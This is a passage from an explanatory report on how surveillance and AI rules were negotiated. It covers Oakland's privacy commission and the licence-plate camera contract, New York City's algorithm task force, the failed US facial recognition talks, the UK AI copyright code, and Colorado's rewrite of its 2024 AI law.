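1. The department writes a report on the tool's likely effects and a policy that says who can use it, for what, and how long the city keeps the data.
2. The commission reviews both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject them. If it takes too long, the department can go to the council without its advice.
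3. The council holds a public hearing, and can approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil liberties.
4. The department reports every year on how it used the tool.

The ordinance also lets residents sue if the city breaks these rules. The commission cannot stop a purchase, but it can make the police answer questions in public before the council decides, while the policy is still easy to change. Its advice supported the council's 2019 ban on city use of facial recognition. The ordinance has survived several changes of mayor, so it counts as durable.

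### The dispute over licence-plate cameras

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing car and records its plate number with the time and place. Police can search the records to find a stolen car or see where a particular driver has been. By 2025 Oakland had about 290 readers from the company Flock Safety, most of them from a 2024 state programme. The police wanted a new two-year contract, worth about $2 million, to keep the readers and add feeds from other cameras, including privately owned ones.

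Adding private feeds required a new policy, so the request went to the commission, which voted 4–2 against the policy in October 2025. Members worried that other agencies could get the data and doubted whether the city could trust the vendor, Flock Safety, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Earlier that year, reporters had found that police in other states had searched Flock's records for immigration investigations, which Oakland has promised not to help with.

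The police also had a serious case for the cameras, crediting them with arrests and citing a 42% fall in vehicle theft in 2025 (Hoodline, 2025). Car theft was also falling nationwide, so it is unclear how much the cameras contributed. The department said it had blocked agencies outside California from its data since it began using the cameras (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract*, 2025). But the San Francisco Chronicle had reported that Oakland police shared camera data with federal agencies in the past. The commission's doubt about data sharing was therefore reasonable, although it had no evidence that the new contract would cause a leak.

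The council at first seemed ready to ignore the commission, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*, a digest of a longer news story. By mid-November two commissioners had resigned in frustration. Brian Hofer, who had chaired the commission and still held a seat in September, sued the city on 17 November over how police handled the data. The next day hundreds of people rallied against the contract, and the council's Public Safety Committee blocked it with a 2–2 vote.

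The contract did not stay stopped for long. A second committee sent it to the full council, which approved it in December by 7 votes to 1, according to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*. At least one of the two committee members who had opposed it, Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown, must have changed sides. The council added conditions:

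- Police cannot share the data with immigration authorities, or with other states investigating abortions or gender-related care.
- Any new data-sharing arrangement needs approval from two officials.
- Independent auditors check the system every three months.
- The city must invite competing bids within 18 months.

The commission lost the vote but got part of what it wanted, since these conditions address the concerns about sharing that led it to say no. The protesters and Hofer's lawsuit also helped bring the conditions about. State law already restricted sharing plate data outside California, so the audits and the new approval rule probably add more than the bans do.

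The same issue returned in 2026. In June the commission reviewed the police department's annual report on the cameras, according to draft minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026). In July police asked the council to let officers search the records for more reasons, and residents objected in comments that the City of Oakland collected. One resident wrote that the cameras had scanned more than 638 million plates in 2025.

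### How often the council listens

The percentage of the commission's recommendations that the council follows would be misleading, because the commission and the police settle most of their differences before the council votes. Officers bring a draft, commissioners ask for changes, and the council usually receives a text that both accept, so it has little reason to object. In April 2026, for instance, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) discussed a tool that lets police see that a communication took place, but not its content. The department agreed to add a statement that it had found no violations of the surveillance policy, and the members then voted for a favourable recommendation.

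The council has backed the commission less reliably when the commission and the police disagree. The licence-plate contract was the most visible test in recent years, and the council overrode the commission within two months. The commission's influence therefore depends on the police preferring a quick agreement to a public fight, which they have less reason to do once they expect to win. Vacancies weaken it further. All the votes recorded in June 2026 came from five members, the smallest possible majority of the commission's nine seats.

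### San Diego

San Diego passed a similar ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that thousands of new streetlights contained cameras whose footage police could use. The ordinance created a nine-member Privacy Advisory Board and gave the city one year to put all its existing surveillance tools through review. It defined surveillance so broadly that it covered hundreds of products, many of them routine. City staff could not write reports on all of them in time, and a volunteer board could not have read that many.

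In 2023 San Diego's council extended the deadline by three years. That summer it approved a police plan for new streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers, against the board's advice. In 2024 it narrowed the definition after the mayor's office complained that reviews were delaying ordinary purchases. The ordinance remains in force, but the council reduced its scope within two years, while Oakland's ordinance has stayed largely intact since 2018.

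## Three processes that broke down: New York City, the US facial recognition talks and UK copyright

New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which worked from 2018 to 2019, had no right to information about the city's software, and its members struggled to learn which programs they were supposed to discuss. Oakland's police, by contrast, must describe a surveillance tool in writing before the city can buy it. The other two processes broke down for different reasons. In the US government's talks on commercial facial recognition, companies had little to fear if the talks failed, and the privacy groups walked out in 2015. In Britain, AI developers and copyright holders ended their talks in early 2024 without a code of practice, probably because they could not agree on what the law already required.

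### New York City's missing list

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of software that helps officials make decisions, such as which benefit claims to check for fraud. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) describes how the bill was weakened. City officials objected at a hearing that publishing the code would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft instead required a public list of every system and its purpose, and added a task force to recommend further rules. In December legislators removed the list too, and the council passed the bill with only the task force remaining, by 47 votes to none.

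Richardson edited this "shadow report", an unofficial counterpart to the task force's own, for the AI Now Institute at New York University. The institute's co-founder, Meredith Whittaker, sat on the task force, so the account comes from one side of the dispute, but the official report and the testimony of two other members support its main points.

Mayor Bill de Blasio let the bill become law in January 2018 without signing it. The law let the mayor choose the members, and he appointed several people recommended by outside critics. Of the 17 members, six worked for agencies that the rules would affect, including the police, the education department and the child protection agency. The other 11 came from outside the city government. They included Whittaker, the computer scientists Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, civil rights lawyers, and the head of a trade group for local technology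 companies. In addition to the 17 members, there were three chairs, all city officials.

The task force worked by consensus, so the outsiders' majority did not help them. The law also gave members no power to demand documents. It expressly exempted agencies from disclosing anything that would reveal proprietary information or interfere with police operations.

Members spent much of the first year debating what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that officials used "to make or assist in making decisions", which could include a spreadsheet. Some members thought this so broad that no agency could comply with the resulting rules. Whittaker defended the broad definition, arguing that a system's purpose matters more than its type, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. For example, a spreadsheet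 formula can determine who qualifies for a benefit.

The members had no real examples on which to test these positions. In April 2019, almost a year after the task force formed, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, told the council that the city had "not identified even a single system" despite many requests. Officials had cited privacy and security, but the two scientists replied that nobody could weigh those concerns without basic details of an actual system. Members had also designed a form for developers to describe each system, but the city made them abandon it at the start of 2019 for reasons that Stoyanovich and Barocas found unclear. They asked the council to give members legal authority to demand information if the city kept refusing.

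At the same hearing the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said the city did not plan to produce a list. A week later the AI Now Institute published its own, compiled from news reports and public documents. City officials eventually worked out a legal review procedure, and the members saw four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

A proper list would have given the members more to discuss. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes software that predicts which children under investigation by the child protection agency are most likely to suffer severe harm. The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year and uses the software's scores to choose about 3,000 for an extra quality check. It first used the software in May 2018, the month de Blasio appointed the task force. The agency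 had a seat on the task force, but none of the four systems the members reviewed came from it.

### What the task force could agree on

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. Its final report, which de Blasio released on 19 November 2019, left most of the six questions in its mandate to a new central office:

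| Question in the law | Answer in the report |
|---|---|
| Which systems should the rules cover? | A list of factors to consider, such as the use of personal data; the office would turn them into guidelines |
| How can people get an explanation of a decision? | An online portal for questions, and guidelines for agencies on answering them |
| How can the city tell whether a system disadvantages a protected group? | The office would develop methods, which would at least compare outcomes and errors across groups |
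| What should happen when a system harms someone in such a group? | Officials would meet promptly and draw up an action plan |
| How can the public learn how each system works? | Agencies would publish information where the law allowed, starting with the most important systems |
| Can the city archive old systems? | Largely unresolved |

According to the report, members who wanted more detailed disclosure, or an office with enforcement powers, could not persuade the others, so the group settled on general wording that everyone accepted. Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". A city spokeswoman defended the report to MuckRock as an "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations".

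The lack of information explains why the recommendations were so abstract, as Stoyanovich and Barocas had predicted in April. It doesn't explain the dispute over enforcement powers, because agency officials could have opposed an office with power over them no matter how many systems they had disclosed. But a list of systems would have strengthened the outsiders' position, because they could have picked out a questionable one and made an agency defend it in public.

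De Blasio signed an order creating an algorithms officer on the day he released the report, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (2019). In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson called the post an effort by the city "to seem like they did something". Stoyanovich was milder, acknowledging in the city's press release that overseeing such systems is difficult.

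### The list becomes law

A week after the report came out, council member Peter Koo, who had pressed the task force's chair for answers that spring, introduced a bill to require every agency to report its algorithmic tools each year. The council passed it in December 2021, and it became law in January 2022, again without a mayor's signature. New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) settled the argument about definitions in a few lines. It covers tools that materially affect the public's rights, benefits or safety, and excludes spreadsheets and calculators that do basic processing.

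Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022 and 86 for 2025. They judge for themselves what counts, and 39 of the 58 agencies in the latest round reported none. Still, the city published that round in March 2026, under a new mayor, so the law passes the fifth test, durability. The task force deserves little of the credit, because legislators had drafted a similar list in 2017, before it existed, and it recommended something weaker. At most, its visible failure helped Koo's bill.

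In November 2025 the council unanimously passed three more bills, which it called the GUARD Act, providing for an independent office to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints from the public (New York City Council, 2025). The office's powers come close to the enforcement powers on which the task force had deadlocked. City & State (2025), a local politics magazine, counted the package as at least the third such attempt in six years. In August 2026 a state audit found that the city had still only partly carried out recommendations made in 2023 on its use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

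### The US talks on commercial facial recognition

The privacy groups in the federal facial recognition talks knew what the technology did, but the companies they were negotiating with could do without an agreement. In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, announced that it would bring the two sides together to write a code of conduct for businesses. The code would apply the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of White House principles that Congress had not enacted, as the law firm Mintz (2015) explains. Signing would be voluntary, but a company that signed and then broke its promise could face federal action for deceiving its customers.

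The US facial recognition talks began in February 2014. After about a dozen meetings, nine groups withdrew together on 16 June 2015. The law firm Hunton's list of the nine includes the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. According to the joint statement published by EFF (2015), every privacy advocate who had taken part throughout was leaving.

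The privacy groups left the talks over consent. They argued that in many contexts a company should identify people by their faces only if those people had chosen to allow it. Industry representatives would not agree to "any concrete scenario" in which this rule would apply, the groups wrote in a letter quoted in domain-b's *Nine privacy groups to withdraw from talks over facial recognition* (2015). The groups had tried what they considered the easiest case, in which an unknown company tracks a person walking down a public street and identifies them by name. They were "unable to obtain agreement even with that basic, specific premise", according to their statement in Common Dreams (2015).

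In a statement in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015), the industry side predicted that the talks could still produce agreement on transparency, notice, data security and "meaningful control" over sharing facial data with outsiders. These terms would let people limit what a company did with a face scan after making it, but the privacy groups wanted people to decide whether the company could make the scan at all.

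The two sides could have compromised on a general consent rule with a list of exceptions, much as Maryland's police and legislators later negotiated a list of crimes. The groups had asked for consent only "in many contexts", which left room for exceptions such as a shop looking for known thieves, since it cannot sensibly ask them for consent.

### Why the companies could wait

Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America blamed the structure of the talks, saying companies had "no incentive" to accept anything that might limit their current or future business (Grant, 2015, *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*). Her explanation fits the circumstances. If the talks failed, companies would face no new federal rule, and many of them preferred that outcome.

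Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University, said in *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until a customer turned it on, partly because of state laws. Yet the trade associations in the talks took a less protective position than their own members. An association also represents its least willing members, and businesses that its members may want to start later, so it can reject a rule that its largest members already follow. Companies negotiating for themselves might have conceded more.

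Bedoya's point about state laws also supports Grant. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect face scans, and people there can sue. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users who had sued under that law. A rule with penalties could therefore change companies' choices about consent, which the federal talks had no way to do.

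Walking out gave the privacy groups no new leverage, because NTIA could not order companies to accept a consent rule. By contrast, when Judge Rakoff resigned from the forensic science commission five months earlier, a single official could reverse the decision he objected to, and did so within two days. Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* reported that NTIA said it was disappointed but that the talks had made good progress, and signalled that they would continue. Bedoya objected that the process was no longer "multistakeholder" without consumer groups.

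### The text that industry finished

On 15 June 2016, a year after the walkout, the remaining participants ended the talks, and some of them agreed on a text. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* offers general guidelines and leaves each operator to decide how to apply them. The drafters argued that uses of the technology varied too much for detailed rules. The text was also now called recommendations instead of a code of conduct, which weakened the plan to enforce it. A regulator can show much more easily that a company has broken a specific promise than that it has broken a guideline it was free to interpret.

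The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), issued jointly with other critics, dismissed the text as "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals". U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) carried the same statement and cited the outcome as a reason to legislate. The groups gave up little by leaving, since the text bound nobody and their signatures would have made it more credible.

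Trade bodies supported the text. The International Biometrics + Identity Association endorsed it within about a week, according to ID Tech Wire, and an executive of the Interactive Advertising Bureau welcomed what participants had learned from one another (Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*). There is no good evidence that any company formally adopted it. The official record, NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, lists statements from five trade associations and none from an individual company. The text is also so loose that it would be hard to tell whether a company was following it.

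### The UK's code on AI and copyright

AI developers train their models on huge numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. UK law lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government planned to extend this exception to all purposes, including commercial AI, but dropped the plan after the creative industries protested.

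The UK government tried negotiation next. In March 2023 it promised a code of practice by that summer, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK AI and copyright voluntary code of practice dropped* (2024). The UK Intellectual Property Office invited technology, creative and research organisations into a working group, which first met in June. Asian Lite's *UK shelves proposed AI copyright code* (2024) names Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI on one side, and the BBC and the Financial Times among the organisations on the other.

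The code was supposed to make data mining licences easier to get while protecting copyright holders. The creative industries wanted to control whether developers used their work. They also wanted developers to disclose what they had used because, as the law firm Linklaters explains, authors cannot enforce their rights against copying they cannot find out about. Developers wanted easy access to large, high-quality datasets. The government described both positions in its response of 6 February 2024, which Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024) reproduces.

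A minister told Parliament that the group had missed the summer deadline and asked for more time (Parallel Parliament). Neither side lost anything by missing it. In its February response, the government announced that the group would "not be able to agree an effective voluntary code" (Mishcon de Reya, *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright/AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

### Why the threat of legislation did not help

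Unlike the US companies, the UK negotiators did face a threat of regulation. The Intellectual Property Office had said that legislation was possible if they failed to agree on a code or to adopt it, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. But the government did not say which side the legislation would favour. Developers could hope for the return of the broad exception of 2022. Copyright holders could point to the group of MPs who, during the talks, urged the government not to widen the exception. Each side could therefore expect the law to move its way, so the threat did not push either of them to compromise.

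The group lacked a starting point that both sides accepted. Copyright holders believed that commercial training without a licence was already illegal, and so thought the code should deal with payment and disclosure. A developer who accepted that view would have conceded the main issue, and perhaps admitted liability for past training. According to Complete Music Update's *Planned UK code of practice on copyright and AI shelved* (2024), the music industry wanted clarity about developers' legal obligations, which a voluntary code could not provide. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from the government, lawyers and the trade press, so it is less certain than the explanations for New York and Washington, which came from participants.

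The government later ran into the same problem without the working group, which supports this view. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Creators objected that this reversed the existing rule, under which a user must ask first. During 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to amend a data bill so that developers would have to disclose their training material. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member, led the effort. The government used its majority in the Commons to remove the duty each time. The bill became law in June 2025 with only a requirement that ministers publish a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

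The report was a weak concession, but its deadline forced ministers to take a position. On 18 March 2026, as the nine months ended, the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose a replacement. In August, responding to a petition for compulsory disclosure with more than 10,000 signatures, it promised only to look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*).

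The courts have not supplied a starting point either. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the AI developer Stability AI and lost most of its case in the High Court in 2025. It took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal is limited, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial, so the appeal cannot decide whether a developer needs a licence to train a model in Britain.

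On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for the creative industries. She complained in the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government still had not said what regulatory action it would take. She first asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas of artists, which it had planned for the summer, and whether a promised group on labelling AI-generated content had made any progress.

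## Colorado's two attempts to agree on an AI law, 2024–2026

Colorado's technology companies and consumer advocates knew what they faced, because the legislature had already passed a strict AI law and set a start date. In Britain's copyright talks, by contrast, the government threatened legislation without indicating what it would contain. The Colorado groups still needed two rounds of talks, one public and one mostly private, to agree on a replacement.

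### The 2024 law and the governor's reservations

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions about who gets a job, a home, a loan, medical treatment, insurance, schooling, legal help or public benefits. It covered any AI system that made one of these "consequential decisions" or was a "substantial factor" in making it.

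The law required developers, which build or sell such software, and deployers, which use it, to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects based on traits such as race, age or disability. Developers had to give deployers details of how they had trained a system, publish a summary of how they managed its risks, and tell the attorney general if they found a significant risk of discrimination. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, review their systems every year, and write an impact assessment covering what a system was for, what data it used and how it might discriminate. They also had to tell people when AI was helping to decide about them, and let them appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties.

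Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy. Connecticut's governor then said he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez went ahead with Colorado's, although Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted him to accept a task force instead. The bill passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

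Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter he called it a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could deter competition. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he hoped the law would prompt a national discussion and that he asked companies and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the start date of 1 February 2026. A week later, a group of trade associations complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had not addressed the great majority of their concerns.

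On 13 June Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised in an open letter to revise the law before it took effect. Phil Weiser was the state's attorney general. They wanted a narrower definition of AI and lighter duties for small companies that only use other firms' software. They also proposed that the attorney general investigate discrimination after the fact instead of making companies disclose information in advance, and said they would "remain open to delays".

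*Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, a Denver Post article by Coltrain and Klamann, later described a broad understanding that the 2024 law would serve as a cudgel to force changes. But less than a month after the signing, the three officials with the most influence over the law had told companies in the open letter that the law would probably get milder and might start late. Companies therefore had less to fear if the talks failed.

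### The public task force

The Colorado General Assembly had also created a body to work on changes to the law. Its *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) turned an older task force on facial recognition into a 26-seat Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. The governor and the legislative leaders of both parties filled 24 seats, and the attorney general and the state's chief information officer each held a seat or could send a delegate. The bill reserved seats for a developer, a deployer, a civil liberties group, a disability group and a police organisation, among others, and let a coalition of unions agree on its own candidate. Four members were legislators. Two of the 2024 law's sponsors led the talks on changing it, with Rodriguez as chair and Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the law in the House, as vice-chair.

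The task force met six times between 29 August 2024 and 31 January 2025. The first meeting dealt with procedure, according to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025). The next four consisted of presentations by professors, state agencies, companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, and groups such as the ACLU and Consumer Reports. Only the last meeting, the day before the report was due, had the recommendations as its listed subject. Members may have bargained between meetings, but they spent most of their time in public meetings listening to speakers.

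The newsletter Byte Back reported that by the last meeting the members had split into an industry bloc and a public interest bloc. Some wanted to extend the small business exemption to developers, but others feared this would undermine accountability. One member suggested dropping the exemption and scaling duties to company size instead. Titone argued that a company's impact matters more than its size, because a small start-up can affect millions of people. Industry advocates warned that disclosures could reveal trade secrets to competitors and foreign adversaries, citing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Public interest members replied that the disclosures would only show whether a company was obeying the law.

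The task force's report sorted the proposed changes into four categories, from easiest to hardest:

1. *Apparent consensus.* There were a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report does not list.
2. *Consensus within reach.* Both sides accepted that there was a problem but not how to fix it. Examples were which decisions count as consequential, what developers must tell deployers, and when a deployer must carry out an impact assessment.
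3. *Consensus only as part of a larger trade.* The two sides could not settle the definition of algorithmic discrimination, for instance, until they had settled what companies must do to prevent it.
4. *Firm disagreement.* The task force made no substantive recommendations on these points.

The report gives seven examples of firm disagreement:

- what makes software a "substantial factor" in a decision;
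- whether to keep the duty of care, or replace it with something stricter or milder;
- whether to keep, shrink or expand the exemption for small businesses;
- whether companies should get a chance to "cure" a violation, meaning to fix it before the attorney general acts;
- how far the law should protect trade secrets;
- what right people should have to appeal a decision;
- how much power the attorney general should have to write rules, and possibly when the law should start.

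These points determined how strict the law would be, so the task force had agreed on very little that mattered. Its general advice was to continue the talks.

### A failed bill and a delay

On 28 April 2025, about ten days before the legislative session ended, Rodriguez introduced a bill to repair the law. Technology companies and venture capitalists criticised it immediately, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the bill, called it inadequate and asked for a one-year delay in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). He warned that the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department, and suggested that, as a first step, deployers might only have to disclose that they were using AI, without carrying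 out impact assessments. Colorado adopted something close to this a year later. Rodriguez gave up on the 2025 bill because few of the task force's participants backed it, and it died on the last day of the session.

Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats kept pressing for a delay, and Polis put the law on the agenda of an August 2025 special session. Two competing bills failed there, mainly because of a dispute over liability. Rodriguez's side wanted developers and deployers to be jointly and severally liable, so that a victim of discrimination could collect all the damages from either company. This would help a claimant who cannot tell whether the software or the employer using it was at fault, but a software firm could end up paying for a customer's misuse of its product.

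Legislators settled for moving the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. They did this through the AI Sunshine Act, a bill that more than 50 civil society organisations had supported, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. Having postponed the law once, they could easily do so again. In October Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said she would support another delay if the next round of talks failed.

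### The governor's work group

Polis convened a new group, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, by a letter of 13 October 2025, and it first met three days later. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) reported 18 members from three camps: AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups. The Gazette reported 19 voting and two non-voting members. Only five people from the task force returned. The work group had no legislators or lobbyists. It had a professional facilitator, which Furman had suggested a year earlier.

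The members met in private. Titone told StateScoop (*Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law*) that the group had excluded legislators because of open-meeting laws. Those laws might have required public sessions if legislators had taken part.

The work group was also "hand-picked", according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The description is fair because no statute defined the seats and Polis chose who would represent each camp, whereas five different officials had filled the seats on the task force. The Colorado Chamber had proposed a similar format in August, so business got the kind of talks it wanted. Polis was not neutral either. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that he had supported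 Republican efforts in Congress to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

But Polis did not fill the consumer seats with people who would agree to anything. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado had already served on the task force, and Marissa Molina represented the Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group. The charge is therefore mainly about who was missing, since legislators and many labour and research groups saw the text only after the members had agreed on it.

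The group met more often once the 2026 legislative session began, and concentrated on liability, appeals and definitions. Members postponed the final vote several times while they argued over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. Talks on other points ran into the night of 16 March 2026, when Furman suggested one more delay. Polis announced a unanimous agreement the next day.

Nearly all the members had voted yes on condition of "targeted revisions", and they did not necessarily want the same ones. Adam Burrows, a venture investor, was one of the few to accept the text as it stood. Titone told Colorado Public Radio (2026) that there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes". Even so, the work group had produced a complete bill ready for the legislature, which the task force never attempted. The published text is labelled "KILO", the code word for the eleventh letter of the alphabet,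 which suggests that the members went through ten earlier drafts.

### What each side gave up

The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's framework, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), and with the law that followed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It covers the points on which task force members firmly disagreed, along with impact assessments, liability, and the treatment of hospitals and insurers.

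| Disputed point | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | Framework, March 2026 | SB 26-189, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision | Software whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Same test as the framework |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid discrimination | None; existing discrimination law applies | None; existing discrimination law applies |
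| Impact assessments | Compulsory for deployers | None | None |
| Small businesses | Partial exemption below 50 employees | No exemption | No exemption |
| Chance to cure | None | 90 days, with no end date | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Appeals | Deployers must offer an appeal | People may ask for human review, where "commercially reasonable" | Deployers must offer human review on request, where "commercially reasonable" |
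| Trade secrets | Exempt from disclosure | Exempt from disclosure | Exempt from disclosure |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Compulsory on notices to people who are turned down | Compulsory on those notices and on corrections and human review |
| Liability for discrimination | No rule on dividing it | Each company pays according to its share of the fault | Each company pays according to its share of the fault |
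| Hospitals and insurers | Some exemptions | Hospitals mostly exempt, except as employers; insurers exempt if they follow state insurance rules on AI | Similar exemptions, tied to compliance with other laws |

Consumer, civil rights and labour groups gave up the most. Suppose a landlord uses software that scores rental applicants. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to study whether the software might discriminate, manage that risk and review the system each year. Under SB 26-189, the landlord has to post a notice that the software is in use and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, give them a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. But nobody has to check in advance whether the software gives disabled people lower scores, and victims have to rely on the state's existing discrimination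 law.

Companies conceded smaller points. The new law covers any software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, so it can apply to simple scoring tools that use no AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately because of this change.

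The liability clause comes closest to an even compromise. Companies avoided joint and several liability, and a developer is not responsible if a customer uses its product in a way the developer never intended or advertised. Claimants kept their existing rights to sue, and a company cannot defend itself by blaming the software.

The work group resolved several of the task force's firm disagreements by dropping the requirements behind them. Dropping the duty of care meant that members no longer had to decide how strict it should be, and dropping the impact assessments and risk programmes left little for small businesses to be exempted from. The task force had expected to need trades of this kind for its third category of issues, but the work group also used them for the fourth, the firm disagreements.

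The consumer side did better on appeals than the open letter of June 2024 had offered. The letter would have replaced the right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general. Under SB 26-189, people can appeal to the company itself, and the reviewer must be trained, examine the evidence and have the power to overturn the decision. The bill's weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable", since a company with thousands of applicants could argue that reviewing each refusal would cost too much.

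### The lawsuit and the vote

In December 2025, three months before the work group voted on its agreement, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order singled out Colorado, suggesting that its law required AI systems to alter truthful outputs, although Government Technology found no such language in the law. The order probably made consumer groups more willing to compromise, because it reduced the chance that the 2024 law would ever apply, but none of them has publicly given it as a reason.

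Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued after the agreement, on 9 April 2026, arguing that the 2024 law was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law forced companies to speak and made them treat people differently by race and sex. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved an arrangement between xAI and Weiser, described in McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). xAI agreed not to ask for an injunction until Colorado had adopted rules under the 2024 law or a replacement. In return, Weiser agreed not to enforce the 2024 law until 14 days after the court had ruled on that request.

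The court order largely removed the 30 June deadline, but the framework was already six weeks old, so the order cannot explain why the work group agreed. It may help explain why consumer groups supported the bill in May. Without a new law, they could expect a long wait for the 2024 law, which a court might strike down. Companies still had a reason to want the bill, because the order was temporary and the 2024 law remained on the books.

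Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, 12 days before the session was due to end. According to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026), it closely resembled the framework. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that at the Senate hearing on 5 May, 12 witnesses supported the bill, 10 asked for amendments, and the work group's facilitator was neutral. Nobody testified against it. The supporters included the ACLU, a disability rights coalition, the Colorado Technology Association, the state's hospitals and a teachers' union. Those asking for amendments included the Colorado Chamber, Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union.

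Labour groups were therefore divided. A coalition that included the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, said it was "cautiously optimistic" and would watch whether workers got the disclosures they needed. Some legislators voted for the bill reluctantly. According to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026), Representative Javier Mabrey told the House that "some regulation is better than none", but he thought Coloradans deserved much stronger protection. EPIC listed the safety and testing requirements that the bill removed and complained that many industries likely to use such software were exempt.

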